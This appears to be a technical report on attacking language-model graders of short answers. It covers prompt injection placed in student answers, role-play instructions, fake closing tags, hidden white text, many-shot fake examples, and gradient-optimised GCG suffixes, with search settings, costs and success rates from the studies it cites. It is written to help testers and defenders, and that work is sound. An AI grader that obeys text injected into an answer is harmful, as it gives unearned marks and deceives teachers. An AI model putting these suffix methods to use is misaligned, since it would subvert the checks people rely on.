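# Manipulating language-model graders of short answers: the attacks, their effect on scores, and how to test a grader

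## How a language model grades a short answer

Automatic short-answer grading uses software to score written answers that run from a phrase to a few sentences. The software judges whether the student has the right idea and mostly ignores style. Researchers have worked on the task for well over a decade, and in the last few years they have moved to large language models such as GPT, Claude or Gemini. These programs learn to continue text by training on very large amounts of it, and their developers then train them further to follow instructions.

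A language model is a convenient grader because a teacher can write marking instructions and the model will more or less follow them. But the student's answer goes to the same model, and it can contain instructions too. Two 2026 studies measured how much students could change their grades this way. *GradingAttack* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), from Jinan University, attacked small open models. *Important You should give me full credits!* (Li, Filippov and colleagues, 2026), from Michigan State University, attacked a mix of open and commercial models. Both first authors have the surname Li, so this report calls the studies "GradingAttack" and "the Michigan State study".

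### From question to score

A grader needs a question, a reference answer (the model solution), usually a rubric (written rules for which content earns which score), and the student's answer. It returns either a right-or-wrong verdict or a score on a small point scale. GradingAttack uses verdicts, coded 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The questions in the Michigan State study are worth 0 to 3 or 0 to 4 points. SciEntsBank, a public collection of answers to science questions, has labels in two, three or five categories (*Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, 2026), so an answer labeled "incorrect" on one scale can get a milder label on another.

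Here is an invented question of the 0-to-3 kind.

- **Question.** A glass of iced water stands in a warm room. After ten minutes there are drops of water on the outside of the glass. Explain where the drops come from.
- **Reference answer.** The glass is colder than the air around it, so water vapour in the air cools against the glass and condenses into liquid.
- **Rubric.** One point for saying that the glass is cold. One point for saying that the water was in the air as vapour. One point for saying that the vapour turned into liquid.
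- **Student answer.** "The ice makes the glass really cold so the water comes through to the outside."

A teacher would give this answer 1 out of 3, because the student has noticed that the cold matters but thinks the glass leaks. On a right-or-wrong scale, the answer would be marked wrong.

To get the same score from a language model, a program first pastes the parts into a template to make the grading prompt, which is the whole text that the grader reads. In the Michigan State study, the template opens with a sentence that gives the model the role of an expert instructor, followed by the question, the student answer, the reference answer and the rubric. The leaking-glass answer therefore has the teacher's material on both sides of it. Templates can be much simpler. In *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark*, Fox, Samra and Jung (2026) gave their models a one-line instruction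 to mark the answer by the mark scheme and return a single whole number.

Next, a tokeniser splits the prompt into tokens. A token is a unit of text, often a word or part of one, with its own number in the model's fixed vocabulary. "Condenses" might be one token or two. The model turns each number into a vector (a long list of numbers) and uses the whole sequence to compute the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. It picks a token, adds it to the end of the sequence, and repeats the process.

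So the score is a token, and the model assigns a probability to each possible score before writing one. Suppose that for the leaking-glass answer it assigns 0.85 to "1", 0.10 to "0", 0.04 to "2" and 0.01 to "3" (these numbers are also invented). It will then usually write "1". An attack on the grade is any text the student can add that shifts probability from "1" to "3" even though the student still believes that glasses leak.

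The program then picks the number out of the model's reply and records it. Prompts commonly ask the model to write out its reasoning before the score. The Michigan State researchers did this because it often makes graders more accurate. The same prompt can also produce different scores on different runs, so programs commonly grade each answer several times. In the Michigan State study, they graded every answer five times and averaged the scores.

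### Trained graders and graders that follow a rubric

According to *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026), older systems usually relied instead on answer length, keywords shared with the reference answer, measures of textual similarity, and supervised classification. In supervised classification, people score a few hundred answers to one question, and a training procedure adjusts a model until its output labels match theirs.

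Gurin Schleifer, Ariely and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring*, built both a trained grader and a prompted grader for the same two biology questions. Their rubric had ten yes-or-no categories per question. For the trained grader, they used a version of BERT, an earlier and smaller type of language model that encodes a text instead of continuing it, and fitted twenty separate classifiers to the answers of 669 students. For the prompted grader, they wrote twenty prompts, each with a role, a task, scoring instructions for one category and, in the fullest version, ten marked examples. A third question would have needed a new set of scored answers for the trained grader, but only new prompts for the prompted one. The Michigan State study describes the same attraction of prompted graders, which use a plain-language rubric in place of a labelled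 dataset.

Suppose a student adds a sentence to the leaking-glass answer asking for full marks. A trained classifier can only output one of its labels, which its training has linked to features of real answers. It was not trained to follow instructions, so the request is just a few odd words that might shift the label by accident. (Students could fool these graders too, for instance by piling up keywords, but they did it by imitating a good answer.) A language model, however, has been trained extensively to follow instructions, and the grader's developers rely on that training when they give the model a rubric.

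### One sequence, with no enforced boundary

The model should obey the teacher's sentences and treat the student's as material to judge, but nothing in the system enforces this. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) writes the usual arrangement as $F(p \,\|\, d)$, where $F$ is the model, $p$ the developer's prompt, $d$ the user's data, and the double bar means that a program joins the two strings end to end. In a grader, $p$ is everything the teacher supplied and $d$ is the student's answer. If the answer goes in the middle of the template, there are two joins instead of one, but the model still receives a single sequence of tokens.

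Databases once had a similar fault. A visitor to a website could type a database command into the box meant for a surname, and the database would run it. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the surname separately so that the database engine can never interpret the surname as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued that language models cannot be fixed this way because inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'". His example is a system that scores job applicants' CVs, one of which contains hidden text asking for approval. An exam answer could contain the same kind of text. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) attributes the difference to the formal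 grammar of SQL, the database language, which lets a parser separate code from data and which English lacks.

Developers put markers around the student's answer and tell the model that everything between them is only an answer. This helps somewhat, but the markers and the warning are also tokens, like the answer itself. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes delimiters, role labels and warnings as useful engineering practice that creates no hard security boundary. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) goes further and offers a proof that perfect prevention is impossible in any model that places instructions and data in the same vector space with no enforced separation between them.

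The proof concerns perfect prevention, which is a very high bar, and doesn't establish how often a particular grader will obey a particular sentence. Developers also train models to give their instructions priority over anything in the data that looks like an instruction. Models trained this way tend to ignore a student's commands, but the tendency is stronger in some than in others, and only a test can measure it in a particular grader.

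Prompt injection, a term that dates from 2022, means placing instructions inside text that the model was meant to treat only as data. A related attack, the jailbreak, gets a model to produce content its developers trained it to refuse, such as help with a weapon. Attacks on graders borrow heavily from jailbreaks but have a different aim, which GradingAttack emphasizes. A grader that writes "3" under a wrong answer has produced nothing that looks harmful, so a filter for dangerous content won't catch it.

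In a token-level attack, the attacker searches for individual tokens that make the desired score more likely. The resulting text is often unreadable. A prompt-level attack uses readable language, such as a fake rubric, a role-play instruction or fake grading examples.

The token-level search normally relies on a gradient. For any quantity the model computes, the gradient is the list of slopes that tells how much the quantity would change if each of the numbers going in moved a little. The quantity in GradingAttack's main formula is a loss,

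$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(\text{wanted score} \mid \text{prompt}),$$

which is large when the wanted score is improbable and close to zero when it is nearly certain. With the invented probabilities above, the loss for "3" is $-\log 0.01$, about 4.6. If an added string raised the probability of "3" to 0.9, the loss would fall to about 0.1. The gradient hints at which exchanges of tokens would bring it down. Computing it takes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so a student facing a commercial grader over the internet cannot do it directly. Prompt-level attacks need only a keyboard.

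### How well these graders agree with people

Several language-model graders mark honest answers well. Manipulation would matter less if they didn't, because nobody would use them. It makes sense to compare their errors with the disagreement between two human markers, which is never zero.

*Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, September 2026) reports on a computer-vision exam that 570 students took. Two people independently marked every student's exam, and their marks differed by an average of 2.61 out of 35. This is the mean absolute error, which ignores the direction of each difference. The best of 171 combinations of model and prompt used Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and its marks differed from the average of the two humans' marks by 1.64 on the same measure.

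That comparison flatters the machine, as Habibullah and colleagues point out, because averaging two markers cancels part of their noise. They therefore ran a fairer test that treats the model as a third marker. For each student they took the model's average distance from the two humans and subtracted the distance between the humans:

$$d = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(|A - G_1| + |A - G_2|\right) - |G_1 - G_2|.$$

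If the humans give 20 and 24 and the model gives 23, the model is 3 away from one and 1 away from the other, an average of 2, and $d$ is $2 - 4 = -2$. A negative average $d$ means that the model disagrees with the humans less than they disagree with each other. Gemini 3 Flash averaged −0.54 marks (95% interval −0.71 to −0.36). GPT-5.5 was about level with a human marker, and Claude Opus 5, with its reasoning mode off, was 1.13 marks worse than one. On a second exam, in machine learning with 1,038 students, the best configurations again disagreed with the humans less than the humans disagreed with each other. Both exams consisted of long programming notebooks from one university, so they are indirect evidence about two-sentence answers. The good results also held only when the teacher's instructions were suitable, and a short "strict grader" preamble made most of the open models grade much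 worse.

Fox and colleagues come closer to the cold-glass question. They had 32,534 answers to mock GCSE papers, the exams that pupils in England, Wales and Northern Ireland sit at about 16, each marked by two qualified examiners. Their measure was quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for identical marks and 0 for agreement no better than chance. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026) gives the formula:

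$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum w_{ij} O_{ij}}{\sum w_{ij} E_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{(i-j)^2}{(N-1)^2}.$$

$O_{ij}$ is the observed share of answers that got $i$ from one marker and $j$ from the other, $E_{ij}$ is the share expected if the markers were independent, and $N$ is the number of possible scores. On a 0-to-3 scale, a disagreement of one point has weight 1/9, two points 4/9, and three points 1, so large disagreements lower the result much more than small ones. In the sciences, agreement was 0.74 between the best model and the examiners, and 0.69 among the examiners themselves. In maths, the figures were 0.86 and 0.84. The researchers work for Medly AI, which sells to this market and wrote the mock exams, so it would be useful for an exam board to repeat the study.

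Hardy (2026), in *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, pooled 890 published results on ten short-answer questions from an old public competition and found that GPT-style models agreed with human scorers less well than BERT-type models did. The models did worse on reading-comprehension questions than on science questions. How consistently humans scored a question did not predict how well the models would score it, so a teacher cannot assume that a model will grade a question well just because people find it easy to mark. Hardy cautions that only the direction of these effects is reliable. The best purely prompted models he names are GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, which are now old.

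However, newer models may not close the gap by themselves. When Gurin Schleifer and colleagues tested their biology graders on 304 new answers, a second human expert's grades were closest to the first's, followed by those of the trained classifiers and then the prompted models. GPT-5.2 did no better than the older GPT-4o when given the same ten examples. The GPT models were inaccurate mainly on partly correct answers. They were off by less than one category in ten on answers that were almost entirely right or entirely wrong. On partly correct answers, GPT-4o was off by three categories or more when given only two examples, while the human expert was consistent across the whole range.

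*Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026) compared prompts over 1,200 exam answers and found that a structured rubric improved every model's agreement with the human markers, up to a weighted kappa of 0.886. But the leaking-glass answer has one idea right and one wrong, and the biology graders did worst on partly correct answers like this. A grader may give it a 0 or a 2 instead of a 1 even when nobody has tampered with it.

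## Who the attacker is and what they can change

Someone who tests a grader first has to decide which attacker to imitate. Security researchers use the term "threat model" for a description of what an attacker wants, can see and can change. A student who wants 3 out of 3 for the leaking-glass answer can change the text of the answer. Whether the student can see or change anything else depends on the school, the software and the kind of assessment.

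### The choices that define a test

An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can compute gradients. An attacker with black-box access sees at most the model's outputs, which for a student usually means a score. In a final exam, the student may see nothing until it is too late to change anything. If a school runs an open model, any student who finds out which model it is can download the same weights. Students can't download a commercial model's weights, but they can usually open an account and practise on the model.

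Students also differ in what they know about the task. They see a homework question days before the deadline and an exam question only when the exam starts. Teachers often share a rubric but rarely a reference answer. A student who knows the question can tailor an attack to its topic, for example by mentioning condensation. A student who doesn't know it needs a universal attack, a single string that they can reuse unchanged on any question. Universal attacks are a concern because once one student finds the string, the rest of the class can copy it.

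The number of tries matters too. Chiang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model as an Assignment Evaluator*, describe a course at National Taiwan University in which students could run GPT-4 on a two-week assignment about 80 times and hand in whichever result they liked. They point out that students could exploit the randomness of the grader by running it until they were satisfied. This needs no attack at all. The invented probabilities for the leaking-glass answer gave "3" a chance of 0.01 on each run. Over 80 independent runs, the chance of at least one "3" is

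$$1 - 0.99^{80} \approx 0.55,$$

and the chance of at least one score of 2 or better is about 0.98. Averaging several runs for each submission, as the Michigan State researchers did, makes such luck much rarer. An attacker with 80 tries can also revise a string each time it fails.

Finally, the attacker may be able to hide the text. *When AI Is Fooled* (2025) studies exam answers that students submit as word-processor files and a teacher uploads to a chatbot for grading. The attacker is offline during the exam, doesn't know the reference answer, and only needs to paste in text and make it white or extremely small. The teacher sees a normal page, but the chatbot also receives the hidden text. The paper tests two goals, a bare pass and a mark in the top quarter of the scale. It also compares grading files separately with grading a whole class's files in one session, as some teachers do. In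 a shared session, one student's hidden text is in the model's input while it grades everyone else.

In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) hid a sixth problem in a PDF of an algebra quiz. It was invisible on the page but present in the text that software extracts. Two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, noticed that the document was odd but solved the sixth problem anyway. They were solving the quiz, not grading it, so this shows only that hidden text reaches the model. A plain-text answer box removes the colour and font size used to hide text, and a grader that works from an image of the page wouldn't receive white text. If students upload files, the tester should too, because pasting the attack into a prompt skips the step that might remove it.

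### Two attackers compared

The GradingAttack researchers gave their attacker a great deal. In their token-level attack, the attacker adds a suffix to the end of the whole grading prompt $P$:

$$P' = P \,\|\, s(P).$$

A gradient-guided search finds the 20-token suffix $s(P)$ in at most 500 rounds. The suffix depends on $P$, so each one is made for a single question and answer. To compute it, the attacker needs the model's weights and everything the teacher wrote, including the reference answer. Computing power is another obstacle, since the experiments as a whole took at least 300 hours on a cluster of 32 data-centre GPUs.

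The paper's main prompt-level attack needs much less. It is a short role-play instruction, worded the same for every question, that tells the grader to pretend the answer is correct. However, in the main version, it also goes outside the student's answer.

The Michigan State study starts from a student. This student can write only in the answer field, submits once, sees at most the final score, and doesn't know the model, the grading prompt or the rubric. The researchers write the student's aim as

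$$x^* = \arg\max_{x} \sum_{i,j} \left[ f(q_i,\, a_{ij} \,\|\, x,\, r_i) - f(q_i,\, a_{ij},\, r_i) \right],$$

where $f$ is the score, $q_i$ a question, $r_i$ its rubric and $a_{ij}$ the answer of student $j$. Each term is the number of points that the string $x$ adds to one answer. The same $x$ appears in every term, so the attacker has to find one string that works well across all the questions and all the students.

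The three attacks in the Michigan State study differ in what they require of a student. Anyone could write the first kind, which uses short, fixed instructions composed without feedback.

For the second kind, a separate language model proposed strings and improved them over several rounds. The researchers scored each proposal on 20 answers to 20 practice questions, with Gemini 3 Flash as the grader, and then used the best string on all five of their graders. A student couldn't do this during an exam that allows one submission, but could do it the week before with a commercial account and some old questions. The result on Gemini 3 Flash therefore represents a student who correctly guessed which model would grade the exam, and the other four results represent a student who guessed wrong.

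The third kind is a many-shot attack, in which the attacker puts 32 false grading examples in front of the answer. The answer box must have room for them. If a school limits answers to 100 words, an attack this long is impossible, and a tester who includes it will make the school's grader look worse than it is.

The Michigan State researchers object that GradingAttack assumes an attacker who tailors the attack to a particular question and knows the question or how the system behaves. They argue that students in an examination typically have no access to the grading prompt, the reference answer or the system's interface, and that an ordinary student may also lack the computing power.

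This is a good objection to the optimised suffixes, and GradingAttack concedes part of it by noting that gradients may not be available in practice. It is weaker against the role-play instruction, which a student could memorise and type under any question. But the student can't put that instruction at the end of the teacher's prompt.

A white-box test is still useful because it looks for something close to the worst case. If a search with full access to the weights can't raise a wrong answer's score from 0 to 1, a student without that access is less likely to do it by the same means. But the search is a heuristic, so its failure doesn't prove that no string would work. The test also covers only one kind of attack, and a model that resists strings of odd tokens can still be manipulated by an instruction in ordinary English.

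The other reason is transfer, where an attacker optimises a string on an open model and then submits it to a grader whose weights they have never seen. Zou and colleagues showed in 2023 that this could work for jailbreaks, with suffixes that got past the safety training of several models, including ChatGPT. A student would still have to guess the teacher's prompt or find a suffix that works across many prompts. All seven graders in GradingAttack's main experiments were open models, so those results don't measure how well a grading suffix transfers to a commercial one. To measure that, a tester would have to build suffixes on an open model and submit them to the grader the school uses.

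### Where in the prompt the text goes

GradingAttack also moved its role-play text around the prompt and measured the attack's success rate, which is the share of the grader's responses that contained the verdict the attacker wanted. The test used GAOKAO23, a set of maths word problems from China's 2023 college entrance examination, with answers written by 42 language models instead of students.

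| Position of the role-play text | Success rate | Could a student put it there? |
|---|---|---|
| After the whole grading prompt | 0.4931 | No |
| Before and after the whole grading prompt | 0.4904 | No |
| After the student answer | 0.2954 | Yes |
| Before and after the student answer | 0.2058 | Yes |
| Before the whole grading prompt | 0.1893 | No |
| Before the student answer | 0.1479 | Yes |

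The researchers don't name the model they used here. It was probably Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, because their main result for that model on the same questions is also 0.4931, and no other model in their main results has that figure.

GradingAttack recommends the first two positions as the most effective, but a student can't write in either. The best position inside the answer field reached about 60% of the top rate, so the paper's headline figures for role-play probably overstate how much the same sentence would help a student, at least with this model and these questions.

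Adding text at the end worked better than adding it at the beginning, both for the whole prompt and for the answer alone. The researchers attribute this to the model being more likely to recognise the role-play cue at the end. This doesn't explain why text on both sides of the answer did worse than text after it alone. I wouldn't rely on that difference, because it comes from one dataset and probably one model, with no error bars.

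The success rates in the first and third rows differ by 20 percentage points, though the two placements may be almost the same. GradingAttack prints an example prompt in which the student's answer comes last, between an opening and a closing tag. If the placement experiment used this template and put the text inside the tags, only the closing tag separates "after the student answer" from "after the whole grading prompt". The tag would then be making the attack less successful, even though it can't enforce anything, and a student would have a reason to type a fake closing tag and continue after it. The program that builds the prompt can remove such tags from answers, and a tester should check that it does.

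Templates differ in where they place the student's answer. The Michigan State template puts it in the middle, so other text always follows the attack. The researchers kept that arrangement throughout, so any success they had did not depend on the favourable position at the end of the prompt. A test should use the school's real template and put the attack only where a student could put it.

### What students have actually done

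Students gamed automatic graders before those graders used language models. In September 2020, The Verge reported on Lazare Simmons, a 12-year-old in Los Angeles who got 50% on his first history assignment on Edgenuity, an online learning platform. Fox Business' *Students outwit remote-learning algorithm to boost grades* reports that the mark arrived less than a second after he submitted his answers. His mother, Dana Simmons, realised that an algorithm had produced it.

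She guessed that the grader was looking for keywords. From then on, Lazare answered each question with two long sentences followed by a jumble of relevant words, and he began to get perfect scores. For a question about the advantages of Constantinople's location, he added "wealth", "caravan", "ship", "India" and "China", according to Techdirt's *Students, Parents Figure Out School Is Using AI To Grade Exams*. Another student told The Verge that keywords worked "more often than not" when the student had no idea of the answer, as The Independent recounts. Others pasted the question into the answer box, and Privacy International's *Students and parents learn to game Edgenuity algorithmic grading system* says that this earned full marks.

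Privacy International also notes that more than 20,000 US schools were using the platform and that short answers were only a small part of the work. According to Curmudgucation's *A Seventh Grader Kicks Edgenuity's Dumb Robograding Butt* (2020), Edgenuity replied that its scores were guidance for teachers, who could override them. This all comes from one newspaper-style investigation and a handful of students, so we can't tell from it how common the trick was.

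The Simmons family didn't have the grader's weights, rubric or technical documentation. They saw a score after every assignment, and that was enough to find a recipe that worked on the next one. Even a student who submits each assignment only once gets dozens of tries over a term. The recipe wasn't prompt injection, because the grader counted keywords and had no instructions that an answer could override.

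Students in the Taiwanese course used injection against a language model whose grades counted. In spring 2024, 1,028 students took the course, an introduction to generative AI in which GPT-4 graded six of the ten assignments, including both essays and answers to questions. Chiang and colleagues report that 47% of the students tried to manipulate GPT-4 for a higher score. The program that recorded the grades searched the model's reply for a set phrase followed by a number, and students found it easy to make the model print what they wanted without meeting the rubric. For at least one essay assignment, the grading prompt included an instruction after the student's text to disregard any changes to the criteria or the score.

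I would not expect 47% in an ordinary class. These students had enrolled in a course on the technology, and about 80% of them studied electrical engineering or computer science. The teachers hadn't banned the attempts, and the students had the grading prompt, access to the same grader and about 80 tries. The model is also more than two years old.

A school may still find it hard to take those advantages away. When Chiang and colleagues surveyed the class, over half of the engineering and computer science students said it would be unacceptable to be graded by a model without seeing the prompt or having access to the grader. About 47% of the liberal arts students agreed. A school that meets this reasonable demand lets attackers learn the rubric and practise, so it should test its grader against an attacker who can do both, instead of the uninformed one in the Michigan State study.

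## Building token-level attacks

An attacker who has the grader's weights can write the attack with an algorithm, usually greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) developed GCG in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* to make chatbots answer harmful requests. They added 20 tokens to the end of a request and kept replacing them, one at a time, until the model was likely to begin its reply with "Sure, here is". GradingAttack uses the same procedure to make the grader likely to give the verdict the attacker wants.

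The target output is simpler in grading than in jailbreaking. Zou and colleagues did not target the word "Sure" alone, because a suffix could make that word likely just by changing the subject, and the model would then answer some harmless question instead. An attack on a grader succeeds if the grader writes "correct", even if it ignores the student's answer.

### One round of the search

Suppose an open model marks answers right or wrong, and would normally mark the leaking-glass answer wrong. The attacker adds a string $s$ of 20 filler tokens, such as exclamation marks, to the grading prompt $P$ and computes the loss for the target "correct", which is minus the logarithm of its probability. If the target has several tokens $t_1, \dots, t_H$, the loss is a sum with one term for each:

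$$\mathcal{L}(s) = -\sum_{k=1}^{H} \log p(t_k \mid P, s, t_1, \dots, t_{k-1}).$$

Suppose "correct" starts with a probability of 0.02, which gives a loss of 3.91. The attacker wants to find the single token swap that would lower the loss most. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 20 positions allow two million possible swaps, too many to try.

The gradient narrows them down. Inside the model, each token starts as a one-hot vector, a list of 100,000 zeros with a single 1 in that token's place. Real text never contains half a token, but the model's formulas would accept one, so the attacker can compute how steeply the loss would change if a little of token $v$ were mixed in at position $i$. Call that slope $g_{i,v}$. The predicted loss after replacing token $u$ with token $v$ is

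$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}} \approx \mathcal{L} + g_{i,v} - g_{i,u}.$$

One backward pass through the model produces all two million slopes. The prediction assumes that the loss changes in a straight line from the current string, but replacing a whole token is a large change, so the prediction is often wrong. GCG therefore uses it only to shortlist replacements. Zou and colleagues kept the 256 most promising tokens at each position, which gave 5,120 possible replacements, and drew 512 of these replacements at random. They then ran the model on each altered prompt and kept the string with the lowest actual loss.

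Here are three of the 512 trials in an invented round:

| Exchange | Loss predicted from the gradient | Actual probability of "correct" | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| New token at position 3 | 2.40 | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| New token at position 7 | 2.90 | 0.03 | 3.51 |
| New token at position 12 | 3.10 | 0.05 | 3.00 |

The exchange at position 3 looked the most promising but raised the loss. If no other trial reached a lower loss than the exchange at position 12, the attacker keeps the new token there and starts the next round from a loss of 3.00. GradingAttack allows up to 500 rounds. Its graders always output their most probable token, so the attack succeeds once "correct" becomes more probable than "incorrect". If those two verdicts share nearly all the probability, this happens when the loss falls below 0.69.

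GCG moves to the best of the 512 trial strings even when that string is slightly worse than the current one. The loss can rise from one round to the next, so a tester should save the best string seen so far.

An older method, AutoPrompt, picks one position in advance in each round and tries exchanges only there. Zou and colleagues gave GCG and AutoPrompt the same number of trials to make Vicuna-7B, a small open model, output exact harmful strings. GCG succeeded on 88% of the strings and AutoPrompt on 25%.

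Two changes make the method more realistic for testing a grader. The first is to move the 20-token string to the end of the student's answer, so that the rest of the school's template comes after it. GCG allows this because the user can specify which positions may change.

A second approach is to look for one string that works on many questions. Zou and colleagues did this by adding up the losses for several prompts and choosing the token replacement with the lowest total. They began with one prompt and added another each time the string worked on all the current ones, which gave better results than starting with all of them. A suffix built on 25 harmful requests to Llama-2 worked on 84% of 100 new requests. The equivalent for grading would be a suffix built on old exam questions and tested on new ones.

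### What a search costs

Zou and colleagues' settings of 500 rounds with 512 trials each require 256,000 runs of the model, plus 500 backward passes. GradingAttack reports 300 hours of computing, but that total covers all the attacks on seven graders and five datasets, so it doesn't show how long one suffix takes.

In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) studied models that compare an answer with a reference answer and output yes or no, which is close to what a grader does. They ran 34,500 of these checks on a 7-billion-parameter model in 15 to 20 minutes on a single A100. At that speed, 256,000 trials would take about two hours, not counting the gradients. This is a rough estimate, since longer prompts take longer, but it suggests that anyone who can rent a GPU for an afternoon could build a single suffix. A tester who wants a separate suffix for each of 100 answers would need more than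 a week on the same GPU.

A search can also be much smaller. Li, Wu and Liu ran GCG for comparison with their own method, which uses no gradients. They used strings of only three tokens and at most 50 rounds of 128 trials per attempt, or 6,400 trials, a fortieth of the full search. They restarted from new random characters until they had 70 different strings that made the model accept an answer it should have rejected. We therefore can't tell from this count how often a single attempt succeeds.

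### Splitting the search in two

In a jailbreak, the target is a whole phrase, and its first token is the hardest to get. Once a model has written "Sure", the rest follows fairly easily. In *Advancing Adversarial Suffix Transfer Learning on Aligned Large Language Models*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2024) noticed that GCG's loss gives every target token equal weight, so the search can use up its rounds improving the easy ones. In their runs on Llama-2, the loss for the first token was still above 10 after 100 rounds, which means a probability below 1 in 20,000.

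DeGCG splits the search into two stages. The first lowers the loss on the target's first token alone. The second starts from the resulting string and lowers the loss on the whole target. With 500 rounds in total for each method, GCG had a success rate of 19.5% on new harmful requests to Llama-2, and DeGCG had a success rate of 39.0%.

The two stages can also run on different models. When Liu and colleagues ran the first on Mistral and the second on Llama-2, 28.9% of the attacks worked. The attacker still needs the weights of both models.

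DeGCG is less useful against a grader. If the verdict is a single token, its two stages have the same loss, so separating them doesn't help. This may be why GCG did better overall than DeGCG in GradingAttack, although the researchers don't explain the result. If the grader replies with a label and then a number, as in "Score: 3", it would write the label anyway. The number is the hard token to control, so a tester should apply the loss to the number alone.

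Liu and colleagues also varied the length of the suffix. On Llama-2, ordinary GCG worked on 19.5% of the test requests with a 20-token suffix and 43.4% with a 100-token one. On OpenChat-3.5, its success rate fell from 69.4% to 56.0%. Length can help or hurt because a longer suffix gives the search more options but also makes the search harder. All of GradingAttack's optimised suffixes had 20 tokens. A tester with time to spare should try other lengths before concluding that a grader resists this kind of attack.

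### Steering the grader's internal judgement

These searches need a target, so the attacker has to know what the grader's reply will look like. Many graders write a paragraph of analysis before the grade, and a student rarely knows the format. Yamamura and Ganguli avoided this problem in *Fooling LLM graders into giving better grades* (December 2024) by targeting the model's internal activity instead of its output.

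They used high-school essays from a public collection by the Hewlett Foundation, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the grader. As the model reads, it carries a vector of 4,096 numbers for each token from one layer to the next. For each combination of essay question and prompt template, the researchers recorded these vectors for about 1,500 essays and had the model grade each essay eight times. They then fitted a simple formula to predict the spread of scores from the vector $x$:

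$$\hat{p} = \text{softmax}(Wx + b).$$

Here $W$ is a table of weights with one row for each possible score, $b$ is a list of constants, and softmax turns the results into probabilities. On essays not used in the fitting, scores predicted from layer 16 of 32 correlated at 0.8 to 0.9 with the scores the model eventually gave. The prediction worked even with the vector at the end of the essay, before the model had written any analysis. So a teacher who asks for reasoning before the score can't assume that the reasoning determines the score.

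The row of $W$ for the highest score points in the direction of "this is a top essay". Yamamura and Ganguli computed it for two essay questions and two templates and got four similar directions, even though the top score was 6 on one question and 3 on the other. So the direction wasn't tied to a particular digit. They averaged the four into a single vector $\bar{w}$ and ran GCG with a new loss,

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = -\,\bar{w} \cdot x(s),$$

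where $x(s)$ is the model's activity at the end of the prompt when the essay carries the suffix $s$. Lowering this loss pushes the activity towards the top-essay direction. They ran 1,000 rounds from each of ten starting points, kept the three best suffixes, and deleted any token that contributed almost nothing to the score.

They then tested the suffixes on two new essay questions with two new templates, one of which gave the model the role of a parent. The suffix came at the end of the essay, where a student could put it. Scores still rose, even though the templates marked off the essay and repeated the grading task after it, two common precautions against injection. The paper charts the gains for each essay but doesn't give an average in the text.

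The best suffix also raised scores on models not used in the search, including larger Llama models, two sizes of Qwen, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro, whose weights are not public. It tended to work less well on the larger model of each family. Essays that already had fairly high scores gained consistently, but the suffix was unreliable for weak essays, whose writers have the most reason to cheat, and sometimes lowered their scores.

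The three suffixes were in broken English. Each contained a request for praise or a claim that the work was perfect, and each had near its start the ordinary word that chat software uses to label the human's turn. When Yamamura and Ganguli removed this word, the gains on Gemini 1.5 Flash dropped sharply. They suspected that the word made the model treat the rest of the suffix as a message from the person it was supposed to obey.

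To check, they trained the base version of Llama-3.1-8B twice on the same set of about two million conversations, once with the normal label and once with a special token that never appears in ordinary text. The suffixes had much less effect on the second copy. The search had produced prompt injections even though it started from random tokens and an activation vector, with no example instructions to copy.

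### Tests since 2024

That experiment used essays rather than short answers, and its models are now several generations old. Later studies have tested optimised strings on other judges, most of them small models.

Maloyan, Ashinov and Namiot (2025), in *Investigating the Vulnerability of LLM-as-a-Judge Architectures to Prompt-Injection Attacks*, attacked two open 3-billion-parameter models that choose the better of two answers. They added a suffix to one answer and counted how often the verdict changed in its favour.

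| Text added to the answer | Qwen2.5-3B | Falcon3-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Random text | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| Tokens of successful suffixes, shuffled | 2.8% | 3.1% |
| Hand-written instruction | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Suffix optimised for a favourable explanation and verdict | 15.2% | 16.7% |
| Suffix optimised for the verdict alone | 31.2% | 32.4% |

The first two rows are controls, and a tester should copy them. Some graders change their scores when an answer merely gets longer or stranger, and without a random string of the same length for comparison, the tester would attribute that change to the search. Optimised suffixes worked much better than hand-written instructions here, while GradingAttack found that its role-play instruction worked better than its suffixes. The comparison depends heavily on which instruction the researchers wrote.

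Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, ran GCG on three open models, using harmful requests. The success rate was 62.6% on a model with 0.5 billion parameters, 39.9% on one with 1 billion, and 4.0% on GPT-OSS-20B, which has 20 billion. They conclude that larger models are harder to attack this way, which may be true, but the three models come from different companies and differ in more than size. The search also ran for only 200 rounds of 100 trials, less than a tenth of the trials Zou and colleagues used, so a longer search might raise the 4.0%.

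The weakness around turn labels has persisted since the models of 2024. Li, Wu and Liu tested strings from their gradient-free search on Omni-Judge, a Llama-based model that checks maths answers. When they discarded every string that contained a chat marker, a role label or a word related to the verdict, the false acceptance rate fell from 30.4% to 1.4%. The same filter barely changed the rate on Qwen3-30B, because ordinary words also fooled that model.

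*Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026) also uses internal activity as a guide, but it targets refusals instead of grades and tries to reduce the large amount of computation that GCG needs. None of these later studies measured how well a gradient-optimised suffix works on a commercial grader.

### What a student could use

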